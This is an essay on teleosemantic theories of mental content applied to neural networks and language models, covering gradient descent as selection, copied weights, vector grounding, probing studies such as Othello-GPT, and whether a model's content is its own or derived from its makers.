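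Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses the example of the meshes to show what a mere sieve lacks. He proposes a broader category, cumulative selection, that requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes it if:

1. its features vary randomly over time;
2. some of its states last longer than others; and
3. how long its present state lasts is similar to how long its recent states lasted.

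Arthur illustrates this with Neander's example of a lottery ticket. The aim is to match seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Someone who draws all seven afresh each time needs about 22 billion attempts on average. If she keeps each correct number and redraws only the others, she needs no more than about 210 on average, even if she has to find them in a fixed order. It makes no difference whether she copies the correct numbers on to a new ticket or rubs out the wrong ones on the old one, so a population of one is enough, provided that each attempt builds on the last.

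Arthur argues that gradient descent meets his conditions. The random selection of training data makes the weights vary. Good values last longer than bad ones because they produce smaller gradients. In the bee-dance example, the first step moved w by 0.8 and the third by 0.032. A low learning rate keeps each state close to the one before.

Arthur offers this application mainly to stimulate ideas, and it does not yet give any weight a function. An item has a selected-effects function only if it lasts because of its effects. A weight that has no effect on the network's output has a gradient of zero, so nothing in the training data causes the program to change it. It may last as long as the most useful weight in the network, but its effects are not the reason it lasts.

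Garson argues that a process can count as selection if it keeps some items rather than others, even if it copies none of them. Philosophers often describe selection instead as a process in which some items leave more copies than others. On Garson's view, selection happens in a brain when it keeps some of the connections between its neurons and loses others, and the surviving connections can acquire new functions as a result.

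Without some restriction, this would assign functions to too many things. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica dissolve and the quartz remains as sand, but nobody thinks that quartz has the function of resisting water. The brain, by contrast, keeps its connections because of what they contribute to a larger system. Similarly, training leaves a network's useful weights almost unchanged because of what they contribute to the output.

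### Changes that are not random

Mutations are random in the sense that they do not occur because they would be useful, whereas the training program calculates each gradient update to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference between training and natural selection, but they do not think it matters to teleosemantics. They argue that both are optimisation processes that create a clear goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

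That argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because a ball rolling into a valley also moves steadily towards a lowest point without having the goal of getting there. Teleosemantics requires a past effect that explains why something is still present, so the question is whether there can be such an effect when changes are directed.

Arthur compares training with selective breeding, in which people control which variants appear. Breeding is still selection, though not natural selection. A cruder way of training the bee-dance network is an even closer comparison. A program could try changing w from 1 to 0.9 and then to 1.1. With 0.9 the network predicts 180 metres, and with 1.1 it predicts 220, so the program keeps 1.1. This is trial and error, and 1.1 is there because it gave the better prediction. Gradient descent moves w in the same direction without trying either value. It would be strange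 if the network lacked a function only because gradient descent skipped the trials.

Gradient descent still differs from the crude version, where 1.1 survives because of an effect it actually had. In gradient descent, the program set the weight to 1.8 because of the effect it calculated a larger weight would have. The new value had no record of success when it first appeared, and selected-effects functions depend on actual effects.

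The answer may be to consider the connection rather than each value it takes. The formula for the gradient multiplies the error by the signal that passed along the connection, which in the bee-dance network is the number of seconds. The connection does not change if the unit sending the signal was silent, but it becomes stronger if the unit was active when the output was too low. Over many examples, training strengthens the connections from units that were active on the right occasions, so those units' actual past activity does explain why they now influence the output.

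This is very close to Dretske's account of the rat that learns to press a lever when it hears a tone. It also fits Shea's requirement that feedback from past outcomes explain why a system produces an outcome now.

The rat and the bee-dance network differ in two further ways. First, food strengthens the rat's connections when the rat succeeds, whereas the network changes only when it makes an error. This seems unimportant, since selection can also maintain an organ just by removing harmful mutations. Second, food is good for the rat, but nothing is obviously good or bad for the network. Shea does not require that learning benefit the learner, but anyone who thinks a function must benefit whatever has it will deny that training can give the network one. People also choose the loss function, which raises the separate question of whose purposes the network serves.

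The answer depends on which processes a theory allows to create functions. No network could satisfy Neander's 1991 definition of an organ's function, because it refers to ancestors and genes, but she offered it only for physiology. If learning or selective retention is enough, as Dretske, Shea, Garson and Papineau hold, gradient descent seems to provide the right kind of history.

### How a system of use begins

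A history of selection gives a state content only if something uses the state. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026), Yiling Wu objects that teleosemantics cannot explain how such use begins. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have states that are directed at something, that the system uses in a way that depends on what they are about, and that can be wrong by a standard within the system, not only by an observer's.

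Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose content, but holds that it can fix what a state means only if other parts of the system already use the state as a guide. If an earlier arrangement explains how that use arose, the same question applies to that arrangement. Calling the use innate only moves the question to the creature's ancestors. Wu compares these explanations to using genetic copying to explain the first thing that ever copied itself.

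Developers can check this argument against a network, because they can observe it from the start. Before training, its random weights already carry signals from the early layers through the later ones to the output. The later layers respond to these signals, but nobody would say that they use them as signs of anything. Training then changes the early and later layers together and strengthens the connections whose signals helped. A producer and a consumer can therefore develop at the same time, starting from only a chain of causes that represented nothing.

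Wu anticipates an answer of this sort and replies that a physical description does not explain why the resulting states count as representations. A teleosemanticist will say that being a representation just consists in having such a history and use. The dispute then shifts from whether teleosemantics is circular to whether it is true. The teleosemanticist does have to accept that there was no exact moment when representation began, just as biologists accept that there was no exact moment when mammals began. The bee-dance network's weight has no function when it is randomly set to 1, and it may have a function after thousands of corrections, but no single correction made the difference.

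Wu's requirement of a standard within the system is harder for a network to meet. A separate program calculates the loss, and after training the network may contain nothing that registers its mistakes. But a hoverfly that chases a pebble need not register its mistake either, so Wu requires more for representation than Millikan does.

Wu also suggests that a language model's states may only be "statistical encodings", which compress the patterns in a body of data without being about anything beyond it. As evidence, though not as proof, Wu cites studies, several of them from 2023 and 2024, in which models did worse when familiar associations between words no longer led to the right answer. The models in those studies were far weaker than current ones, and a poor result could also mean that a model represents its subject badly rather than not at all. A state could also both compress patterns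 in the data and represent something beyond it, since a compressed record could, like anything else, acquire a function.

### Copied weights

Developers usually train a large network once and then copy its weights to many computers. A new copy has never made a prediction or been corrected, but it resembles Swampman only superficially. It has its weights because the original had them, whereas Swampman matches Davidson by coincidence. If training had left w at 1.7 instead of 1.99, w would be 1.7 in the copy too.

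Functions normally pass from one item to another through copying of this kind. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did. If training gave the original's weights a function, the copy's weights should inherit it, at least on theories like Millikan's that allow functions to pass on without genes. The copy can then also malfunction. If a faulty disk changes the copy's w to 0.3, the weight still has the function of turning seconds into distances but performs it badly. A network that started with a random w of 0.3 would not be malfunctioning, because its weight would have no function yet.

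Inherited functions can change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that had the function of flight, but no longer have that function. To allow for this, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that functions depend on recent selection. If a company trains one copy of the bee-dance network further on the dances of a species that waggles more slowly, that copy's weight will acquire a new function, while the other copies keep the old one.

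Copies of a trained model that nobody retrains are a puzzle for theories that base functions on recent selection, because their weights stay fixed and there is no variation for selection to act on. A proposal by Schwartz, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was meant for organs but would help here. It says that a trait that has stopped varying keeps its function as long as it remains useful. A copy that people still rely on would therefore keep its functions, while one forgotten on an old disk might lose them. This follows from the idea that functions can lapse, though it sounds odd because nothing about the forgotten copy has changed.

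Two copies of a model on two computers have separate but matching sets of representations. Each computer stores its own weights, and if both copies process the same sentence, each produces its own pattern of activation. The two sets have the same content, as far as that content comes from training, because both copies inherit it from a single history. By contrast, Bing's and Bang's matching stores of information came from different men.

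The copies could later end up like Bing and Bang. Suppose two people talk to different copies and describe different men in exactly the same words. The copies' patterns of activation would be identical. If Millikan's account of unicepts also applies to such temporary states, each pattern is about a different man, because the information in it came from him.

Representations are harder to count when several conversations use the same computer, because one set of weights in its memory can serve them all at once, while each conversation has its own activations. This tests Millikan's claim that nobody can share a unicept. If the whole installation is a single individual, the stored weights belong to it alone and Millikan's claim holds. If each conversation involves a separate agent, these agents share a physical store in a way that no two people can.

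## What a language model's inner states are about

The bee-dance network learned from examples that included the real distance to the nectar, so if training gave its weight a function, that function concerns nectar. A language model learns mostly from text. During pre-training, the first stage, gradient descent makes the model better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If this process gives the model's inner states content, they could be about patterns in the text, what people believe, or the world they write about.

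Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody hears about it. To adapt the case slightly, suppose that a company then trains a language model on text that calls Warsaw the capital, and that the annotators who judge the model's answers also believe it is. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, a pattern of activation, W, makes the model answer "Warsaw".

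W is correct if it represents which word usually comes next or what people believe, but false if it represents which city is the capital. Once the news spreads, W will be false if it represents what people believe, because most people will know that Warsaw isn't the capital. It will still be correct for a while if it represents which word usually comes next, because most texts will still say "Warsaw".

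| What W represents | Before the news spreads | After the news spreads, but before most texts change |
|---|---|---|
| Which word usually comes next | correct | correct |
| What people currently believe | correct | error |
| Which city is the capital | error | error |

A state that led the model to answer "Kraków" would get the opposite verdict in every case.

### The vector grounding problem

Philosophers asked a similar question about earlier AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to fixed rules. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She can look up characters and find other characters, but she never learns what any of them are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models seem to have the same problem with vectors, the lists of numbers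 that encode tokens. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "coconut" may end up near "palm", but this only relates one vector to another. The vector grounding problem is to explain how such vectors could be about coconuts without depending on somebody's interpretation.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the difficulty with a story in which two castaways on separate islands exchange telegraph messages and a highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus knows no English and has no experience of coconuts, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Later it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. Many people feel that its messages about coconuts have no meaning except what the castaway reads into them.

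Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is wrong about language models. Researchers use the word "grounding" for several things, including links between a word and a picture, or between a word and a database. Such links connect one representation to another and leave open how either comes to be about anything outside the system. The connection that matters here is the one between a representation and the thing itself, which they call referential grounding. Drawing on Millikan, Neander and Shea, they propose that a state has this connection to a thing if:

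1. it carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes; and
2. evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system to succeed.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models easily meet the first condition. People write about Warsaw partly because of what Warsaw is like, so their texts carry information about the city, and training passes some of it on to the model. They cite experiments in which researchers recovered facts about the world from models' activations. The model gets this information through other people, as most people do when they learn about enriched uranium, though the model depends on other people for everything it learns.

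Williams sees a difficulty in how weakly words correlate with the presence of the things they refer to. People talk about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or already eaten, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But this doesn't mean that text carries little information about coconuts in general. Thousands of sentences, most written with no coconut nearby, can together carry the information that coconuts grow on palms.

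In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2023) raises a different objection. A fly controls the firing of a cell in a frog's eye from moment to moment, so the firing stops if the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's weights, but no fire controls its activations in this way. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where "outside" soon comes to mean a lethal vacuum. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air because its states vary with texts about the Earth and not with its surroundings.

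The Mars case shows that the model's information can go out of date, but so can a person's. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw, a hermit who had heard no news for years might still believe that Warsaw was the capital. This would be a false belief about Poland, not a true one about old newspapers. Cojocariu is right that the model has nothing like the frog's moment-to-moment contact with flies, but content may not require such contact, since most human beliefs about distant places lack it too.

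### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Smoke and tree rings carry information without representing anything, so the argument depends on the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main case for it concerns fine-tuning. In their simplified example, a company shows judges pairs of answers from a model and asks which is more truthful. A training method called direct preference optimisation then raises the probability of the preferred answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. Success now depends on how things are in the world, so inner states that carry information about the facts help the model to produce the preferred answers, and they survive the training. On this account, W has the function of tracking which city is Poland's capital, and it represents the capital as Warsaw.

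*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the inner states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs as expressed in texts and annotations. On this view, W would be correct until the news about Kraków spread. The paper holds that a system can still be competent about the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states that are directed at the world.

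Cojocariu's description of fine-tuning supports this reading. An annotator compares the model's answer with her own beliefs, and the training program receives only her verdict. If the model had answered "Kraków", she would have marked it down, but the actual location of the capital affects training only through what she believes. Cojocariu concludes that the model derives its connection to the world from the annotators. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes, whereas a model is not penalized for a false answer if the annotator makes the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

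A single mistaken verdict does not settle whether the model's states are about the world or about annotators' beliefs, because on teleosemantic theories content depends on what explains a history of success. Annotators have presumably also approved "Paris" as the capital of France and "Beijing" as the capital of China, where their beliefs match the facts. The belief reading fits every verdict, while the world reading fits all but one. But as the quoverfly rule showed, a reading can fit every past case without explaining the past successes.

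Shea's way of choosing between correlations gives a result here that depends on what counts as success. If success is an annotator's approval, agreement with her beliefs explains it directly, and agreement with the facts explains it only because her beliefs are usually true. W would then represent what annotators believe. If success is giving a true answer, agreement with the facts explains it directly. Shea allows a designer's intentions to determine a system's task, and a company that tells annotators to reward truth presumably wants true answers and would regard their verdict on "Kraków" as an error in its data. On that view W is false, though its content depends partly on what the company intended.

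A theory based only on the corrections themselves, and not on the company's intentions, favours the belief reading. This seems the strongest part of the 2026 paper's challenge, but it applies less well where people's opinions do not determine the feedback. For example, developers also train models to write computer programs, rewarding them automatically when a program passes its tests. If everyone wrongly believes that a certain command sorts a list in ascending order, a model that relies on this belief will write programs that fail. What the command actually does, rather than what people think it does, therefore explains which inner states survive.

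Another philosopher, Grindrod, objects that fine-tuning contributes too little to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since models could already produce impressive text after pre-training alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate matters, since simple animals can have states with content and a very capable system might have none. This is a good reply, but it has an odd consequence, which they accept. Suppose two models end up with the same weights, one through pre-training and fine-tuning and the other, by luck, through pre-training alone. If W owes its content to fine-tuning, the first model has made a mistake about Poland, while the matching state in the second has no such content.

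### What text prediction could select for

The twin's states would still have content about Poland if pre-training alone can supply it, but Williams explains why this is doubtful. In pre-training, the model is scored only on whether it gave a high probability to the token that came next. It is not penalized if the most likely continuation of a sentence is false. A model that has only learned to predict text therefore still succeeds when it predicts "Warsaw", even after the capital has moved. Ruyant makes a related claim about whole models, rather than their inner states, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed, and does not directly represent the world.

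A system's overall task does not determine what each of its parts represents. A bookmaker who sets odds according to what the public will bet may still need to know which horse is fastest. Similarly, a model might represent facts about the world to help it predict text. In Williams's example, a model predicts a passage written in the style of someone who is bad at geography. It might first represent a country's real capital and then depart from it to predict the writer's mistake, or it might go straight from one set of words to another without representing any real city. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the first possibility by saying that a state's immediate function may be to help predict the next token, while its ultimate function concerns something beyond the text. They are more tentative about this than about their argument from fine-tuning.

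Evidence for the first possibility is often a structural correspondence, the mirroring of relations that Shea found in rats' place cells. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave colour words to three language models and compared their activations with a standard map of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in models' activations that arrange historical events by date and places by location.

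Williams argues that such findings do not yet show what the activations represent. A correspondence may be a coincidence, as it would be if distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain matched distances between asteroids in another galaxy. More plausibly, a correspondence with colours may be a side effect of the model capturing only the statistics of colour words. Writers use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours look, so those statistics have a structure similar to that of the colours themselves.

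Williams therefore adopts Shea's condition that the system must exploit the correspondence, and divides it into two requirements:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must respond to the relations between the inner states, and not just to each state separately.
- **Success relevance:** the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the relations between the things represented.

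An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick bears on the first requirement. When they asked language models about capitals, they found that, at certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations. In one example, the model was on course to answer "Poland" before this step and answered "Warsaw" after it. When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but where it worked, the result suggests that the model relies on a consistent relation between its states for countries and its states for capitals. The experiment does not show whether these states concern cities or the words for them.

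Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the second requirement. They trained probes, small additional programs that read information from a model's activations, to estimate the latitude and longitude of a city named in the text. When they pushed the activations further from the values that matched the city's real location, the models became clearly worse at naming its country. Pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams points out two gaps in the study. Because these models had only learned to predict text, the researchers should have scored their answers by how probable they were, not by whether they were true. The researchers also altered only the correspondence with geography, without comparing it to a correspondence with word statistics.

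Williams proposes an experiment using cases where a country's capital differs from the city most often mentioned with it. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could alter a model's activations to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable text for a pre-trained model and more truthful answers for a model fine-tuned for accuracy.

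This would be a good way to distinguish patterns in text from facts about the world, but not facts from beliefs that everyone has. Researchers who had not heard about Kraków would score "Warsaw" as truthful, and would count it as damage if any change made the model say "Kraków".

### The model that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that predicting sequences can produce more than word statistics comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

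Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million Othello games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each token stood for the square where a player had put a disc. Nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another model on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

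They next looked for information about the board inside the model, training probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's activations alone. The best probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes trained on an untrained model's activations.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then let the model finish its computation. If the model was using an inner board, the moves it predicted should now be legal in the altered position. Measured against the legal moves in that position, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, which cannot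 have appeared in the model's training data.

Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes because simpler ones, which looked for black and white discs in fixed directions of the activations, were wrong about a fifth of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that simple probes work very well if they distinguish discs belonging to the player about to move from discs belonging to the opponent. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so this distinction suits its task better than the one between black and white. This is a small example of a system whose categories differ from the ones researchers first looked for.

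Later work has complicated the result. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model works out the position with many narrow rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure. This finding concerns how the inner board arises. It does not by itself show that the model lacks one, since a frog's fly detector is also a crude heuristic. A study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) is more damaging to any general claim. They tested whether models treat different lists of moves as equivalent when they lead to the same position. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, even though most of its predicted moves were legal.

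The Othello model meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions fairly clearly. Its states carry information about the board position, and training kept them because this information improved its predictions. A list of legal moves completely determines the position, so tracking the true position always helps the model predict the next move. Ordinary text, by contrast, can be wrong about the world. If everyone wrote that Poland's capital was Warsaw when it was actually Kraków, tracking the true capital would make a model worse at predicting what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think that pre-training is most likely to produce content about something beyond the text in domains with strict formal rules.

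Researchers have also intervened on models trained on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activation in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs in response to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in several languages. When researchers fixed the pattern's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model does, but its content could be either the bridge or a cluster of descriptions and pictures that people associate with the bridge. Amplifying a pattern with either content would make the model talk about the bridge.

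### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, even though a model that sees Kraków does not have to rely on what people say about it. They think a camera is unnecessary because the right training on text can be enough. To show that it is insufficient, they consider CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so it is doubtful whether its states have the function of tracking anything beyond what matching requires. A picture is also just another input, and a system's response to a pattern of pixels is about a city only if the system has the right history.

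Engineers have connected language models to robots by having the model break a request, such as help with a spilled drink, into steps that other software carries out. If the model was trained beforehand and only on text, the movements of the robot's arm played no part in selecting its inner states, so on teleosemantic theories, attaching the arm gives those states no new content.

This argument does not apply to robots whose training combines perception, action and success. In a 2026 article about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. Developers train these models on images and language together with records of the robot's joint positions and movements. Some of the resulting inner states persist because they help the robot choose movements that have the right effect on nearby objects.

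Suppose every text and every annotator says that a new kind of jar opens anticlockwise, when it opens clockwise. The annotators would reward a language model for answering "anticlockwise". A robot rewarded only when the jar opens would get no reward for turning the lid that way. The state that guides its hand would come to track how the lid actually turns, much as a frog's signal tracks food. Neither the text reading nor the belief reading can explain why that state survived.

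The difference is smaller if the robot learns only by copying recorded movements, because a movement then counts as correct when it matches the recording. The robot is then connected to the world through people, as a model trained on text is. But a person who recorded herself opening the jar had to turn the lid clockwise, even if she believed it turns the other way. Recordings of successful actions are therefore less likely than texts to pass on false beliefs about the objects. Training with jars also doesn't connect a robot's states about Poland more directly to Poland. Even in a single machine, some states might be about the world while others are about what people say.

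### Words that bring their own meaning

Grindrod doubts that language models' inner states are about the world, but he thinks the sentences they produce can be. In his view, philosophers have been applying theories of thought when they should have used theories of language. A word belongs to a public language that existed before any particular speaker, and someone who takes part in that language can use the word meaningfully while contributing very little to its meaning.

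One theory Grindrod uses comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished two ways of using a name. Some people deal directly with the person or place named, and add to what the community knows about it. Others just pick up the name and some of the information that goes with it, as everyone alive today has done with "Aristotle". Both groups really use the name. Grindrod suggests that language models belong to the second group for every name they use. When they use the name "Warsaw", they depend on people who have been there, as does anyone who has only read about the city.

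He also applies Millikan's theory of language, on which words survive because they serve both speakers and hearers. People keep using "Warsaw" because it has helped them communicate about Warsaw, and each use is a copy of earlier ones. The word's past usefulness also partly explains why a language model produces it, because the model has learned from a long record of people using it successfully. The model's output therefore belongs to the same family of copies as people's uses of it. By contrast, if an ant happens to trace "Warsaw" in the sand, the word's past usefulness does not explain why the letters are there.

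The English sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" becomes false once the capital moves. If the model's output is that English sentence, the output is then false, even if W represents only which word usually comes next and is correct about that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's output has no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain kinds of intention that language models cannot plausibly have. Ambiguous words give this view some support. When a person says "bank", her intention normally determines whether she means a riverside or a business, and a model without intentions would need something else to settle the meaning. Grindrod mentions that later parts of a conversation might settle which meaning a word had, but he leaves the problem largely open. The problem is less pressing for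 "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", because there is little doubt which city and country the words name.

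## Whether the content belongs to the machine or to its makers

The word "Warsaw" gets its meaning from the people who use it, even when a language model prints it. The content of activation pattern W might be derived in the same way, if W is about Poland's capital only because engineers and users treat it that way. Underived content does not depend on anyone's interpretation or design. Most people assume their own thoughts have underived content, since a person can think about Warsaw whether or not anyone interprets her.

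### Searle's room and Dennett's coin machine

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer's states have only derived content, not content of their own. He imagined himself in a locked room with Chinese characters and English rules for matching them by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot give symbols a meaning, and that they have meaning only for the people who write the program and read the answers. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies his distinction to language models, and describes derived content as content that users and interpretive practices attribute to a system from outside.

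Teleosemanticists can agree with much of this. Most of their theories deny content to the randomly generated network, even though it runs the same program as the trained one. They add that a system's history may give it content that its program alone does not, and Searle's story leaves open how the rules in the room came about. The story is also about what the man understands, which is a separate question from whether any state in the room represents something.

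Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, starts with the "two-bitser", a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, that means roughly "US quarter here now". Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. This counts as a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the device want it to detect quarters.

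The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 were made from the same metal stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines cannot distinguish them. If somebody installs the two-bitser in Panama, it is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter, although nothing inside it has changed. Dennett agrees with Millikan about when the meaning of its states changes. The device is right about the first quarter-balboa it accepts if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it could detect those coins. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and its states acquire their new meaning only when somebody puts it to use.

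Few philosophers would object to this treatment of a vending machine, but Dennett controversially treats people the same way. He imagines someone who has himself frozen until 2401 inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It makes plans that its designer never considered, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its passenger. Anyone who thinks that artefacts can have only derived content must say that this robot's content is derived. But on Richard Dawkins's view, organisms are also survival machines, which natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's content is derived, so is ours.

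Unlike genes, though, the robot's designer has thoughts from which the robot could borrow content. Dennett himself holds that natural selection involves no representation. The content of human thoughts may depend on a history outside the individual without being borrowed from anyone who already had content. It is underived in that sense, and Dennett's argument gives no reason to deny this.

His other conclusions do not depend on the word "derived". One, which Millikan also accepts, is that people have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean. The other is that when the evidence supports more than one account of what a state is for, there is no deeper fact about which is right. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Jones sees one and has the thought he would normally have on seeing a horse. Dennett's opponents insist that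 he must be thinking either of a horse or of a schmorse, however hard it is to find out which. Dennett thinks there need be no right answer, just as there need be none about the two-bitser's state on its first day in Panama.

### Content that rests on a designer's intentions

A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because a designer or user intended it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such functions cannot ground underived content. A theory that relied on them would be circular, because it would explain content by functions and functions by intentions, which already have content. A theory of chatbots alone could avoid the circularity by leaving human intentions to be explained by evolution and learning, but the chatbot's content would then be derived from those intentions.

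Shea accepts this. He counts a designer's intentions as one source of task functions because designed systems behave much like evolved ones, but he excludes them from his account of where underived content comes from. He also notes that design and evolution can give the same thing different functions. If someone used a glow-worm as a switch to turn on the heating when it gets dark, the glow-worm's response to darkness would have one function from evolution and another from that person's use of it. A trained network might likewise have states with both underived and derived content.

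A conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), argues that the borrowed kind is the one that matters for AI. It defines two "deployment functions":

- A system has the function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's doing G by doing F.

Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from intentions, because engineers don't know enough about what the parts do to have intentions about them. The paper's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that could withstand the sea. The minerals help it do so by forming the plates, so forming plates is their function.

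On this view, a model that has only learned to predict text can represent facts about Poland, as long as a company deploys it to answer factual questions. W would then become false if the capital moved. If a game show used another copy to guess what most viewers would answer, W in that copy would represent public opinion and would stay correct until news of the move spread. The copies would differ in the same way as two-bitsers in Ohio and Panama. The paper presents this as an advantage, because researchers who study a network's inner workings usually want to know how its parts contribute to its current use. That is a good reason for engineers to adopt the definition, but it cannot show that a model has any content of its own.

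*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper about legal accountability, argues that human intentions constitute every machine-learning system, since people select the data, label the examples and set the loss function. It concludes that a system's output expresses those intentions and not the machine's own.

But people's intentions can explain why a learning process took place without determining what the learned states are about. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The parent may have planned the lesson, yet nobody would say that the child's inner states have only borrowed content. Training can also produce states that nobody planned, such as those the Othello model uses to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's.

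One way to test whether content belongs to the machine or to its makers is to change the makers' intentions and keep the training the same. This is a better test than asking whether the makers foresaw a state, because the minerals in Roman concrete were unforeseen too. Suppose one team trains an Othello model to advise players, and another trains one to compress records of games. Predicting the next move is equally useful for both purposes. If both teams start with the same weights and use the same data in the same order, every correction will be the same. A theory that bases content on what training preserved, and why, then gives the two models' states the same content despite the teams' different aims. Or suppose a programmer means to reward legal moves but loads the wrong file, so that the program rewards illegal ones. Training will preserve whatever helps to predict illegal moves, regardless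 of what the programmer intended.

This seems the best argument that training can give a machine underived content, but it has a drawback. If the company's intentions no longer count towards what W represents, the feedback from human raters favours reading W as representing what those raters believe. So the content that is most plausibly the machine's own may not be the content its users care about.

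Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could not have underived content when it was first built but could acquire it by learning. Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between a learning period, in which a state gets its meaning, and a later period, in which it can be mistaken. He asked what marks the end of the learning period. Many networks have something like such a marker, because developers stop training and fix the weights. The line is less arbitrary there than in an animal that never stops learning, though developers still choose when to stop.

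Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, defends a view on which content belongs to neither the machine nor its makers. The frog's signal correlates with both nutritious flying objects and small dark things. Shea takes the first correlation to determine the signal's content because it explains the frog's success more directly. Egan replies that both correlations are objective, and that the first is more direct only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. She concludes that the inner states are real and explain behaviour, but that their content is a "gloss", a convenient shorthand theorists use for some of the facts about correlation and success.

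W fits Egan's diagnosis rather well, since its content seemed to depend on whether success meant approval or truth. A defender of Shea could answer that the theorist doesn't choose which one counts as success, because only the raters' verdicts reached the training program. That gives some reason to prefer approval, but it doesn't fully answer Egan, who could say that the verdicts depended on both the raters' beliefs and the facts that had led to those beliefs.

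### Whether only living things have functions of their own

A heart pumps blood that feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own, so it helps to keep itself in existence. The organisational theory of function (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) defines biological functions by such loops. Roughly, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised whole that in turn maintains the part, and if different parts of the whole contribute in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, but its parts don't contribute in different ways, so they have no functions. Because function in this theory depends on how a system is organised now, Swampman's heart would have a function from the start.

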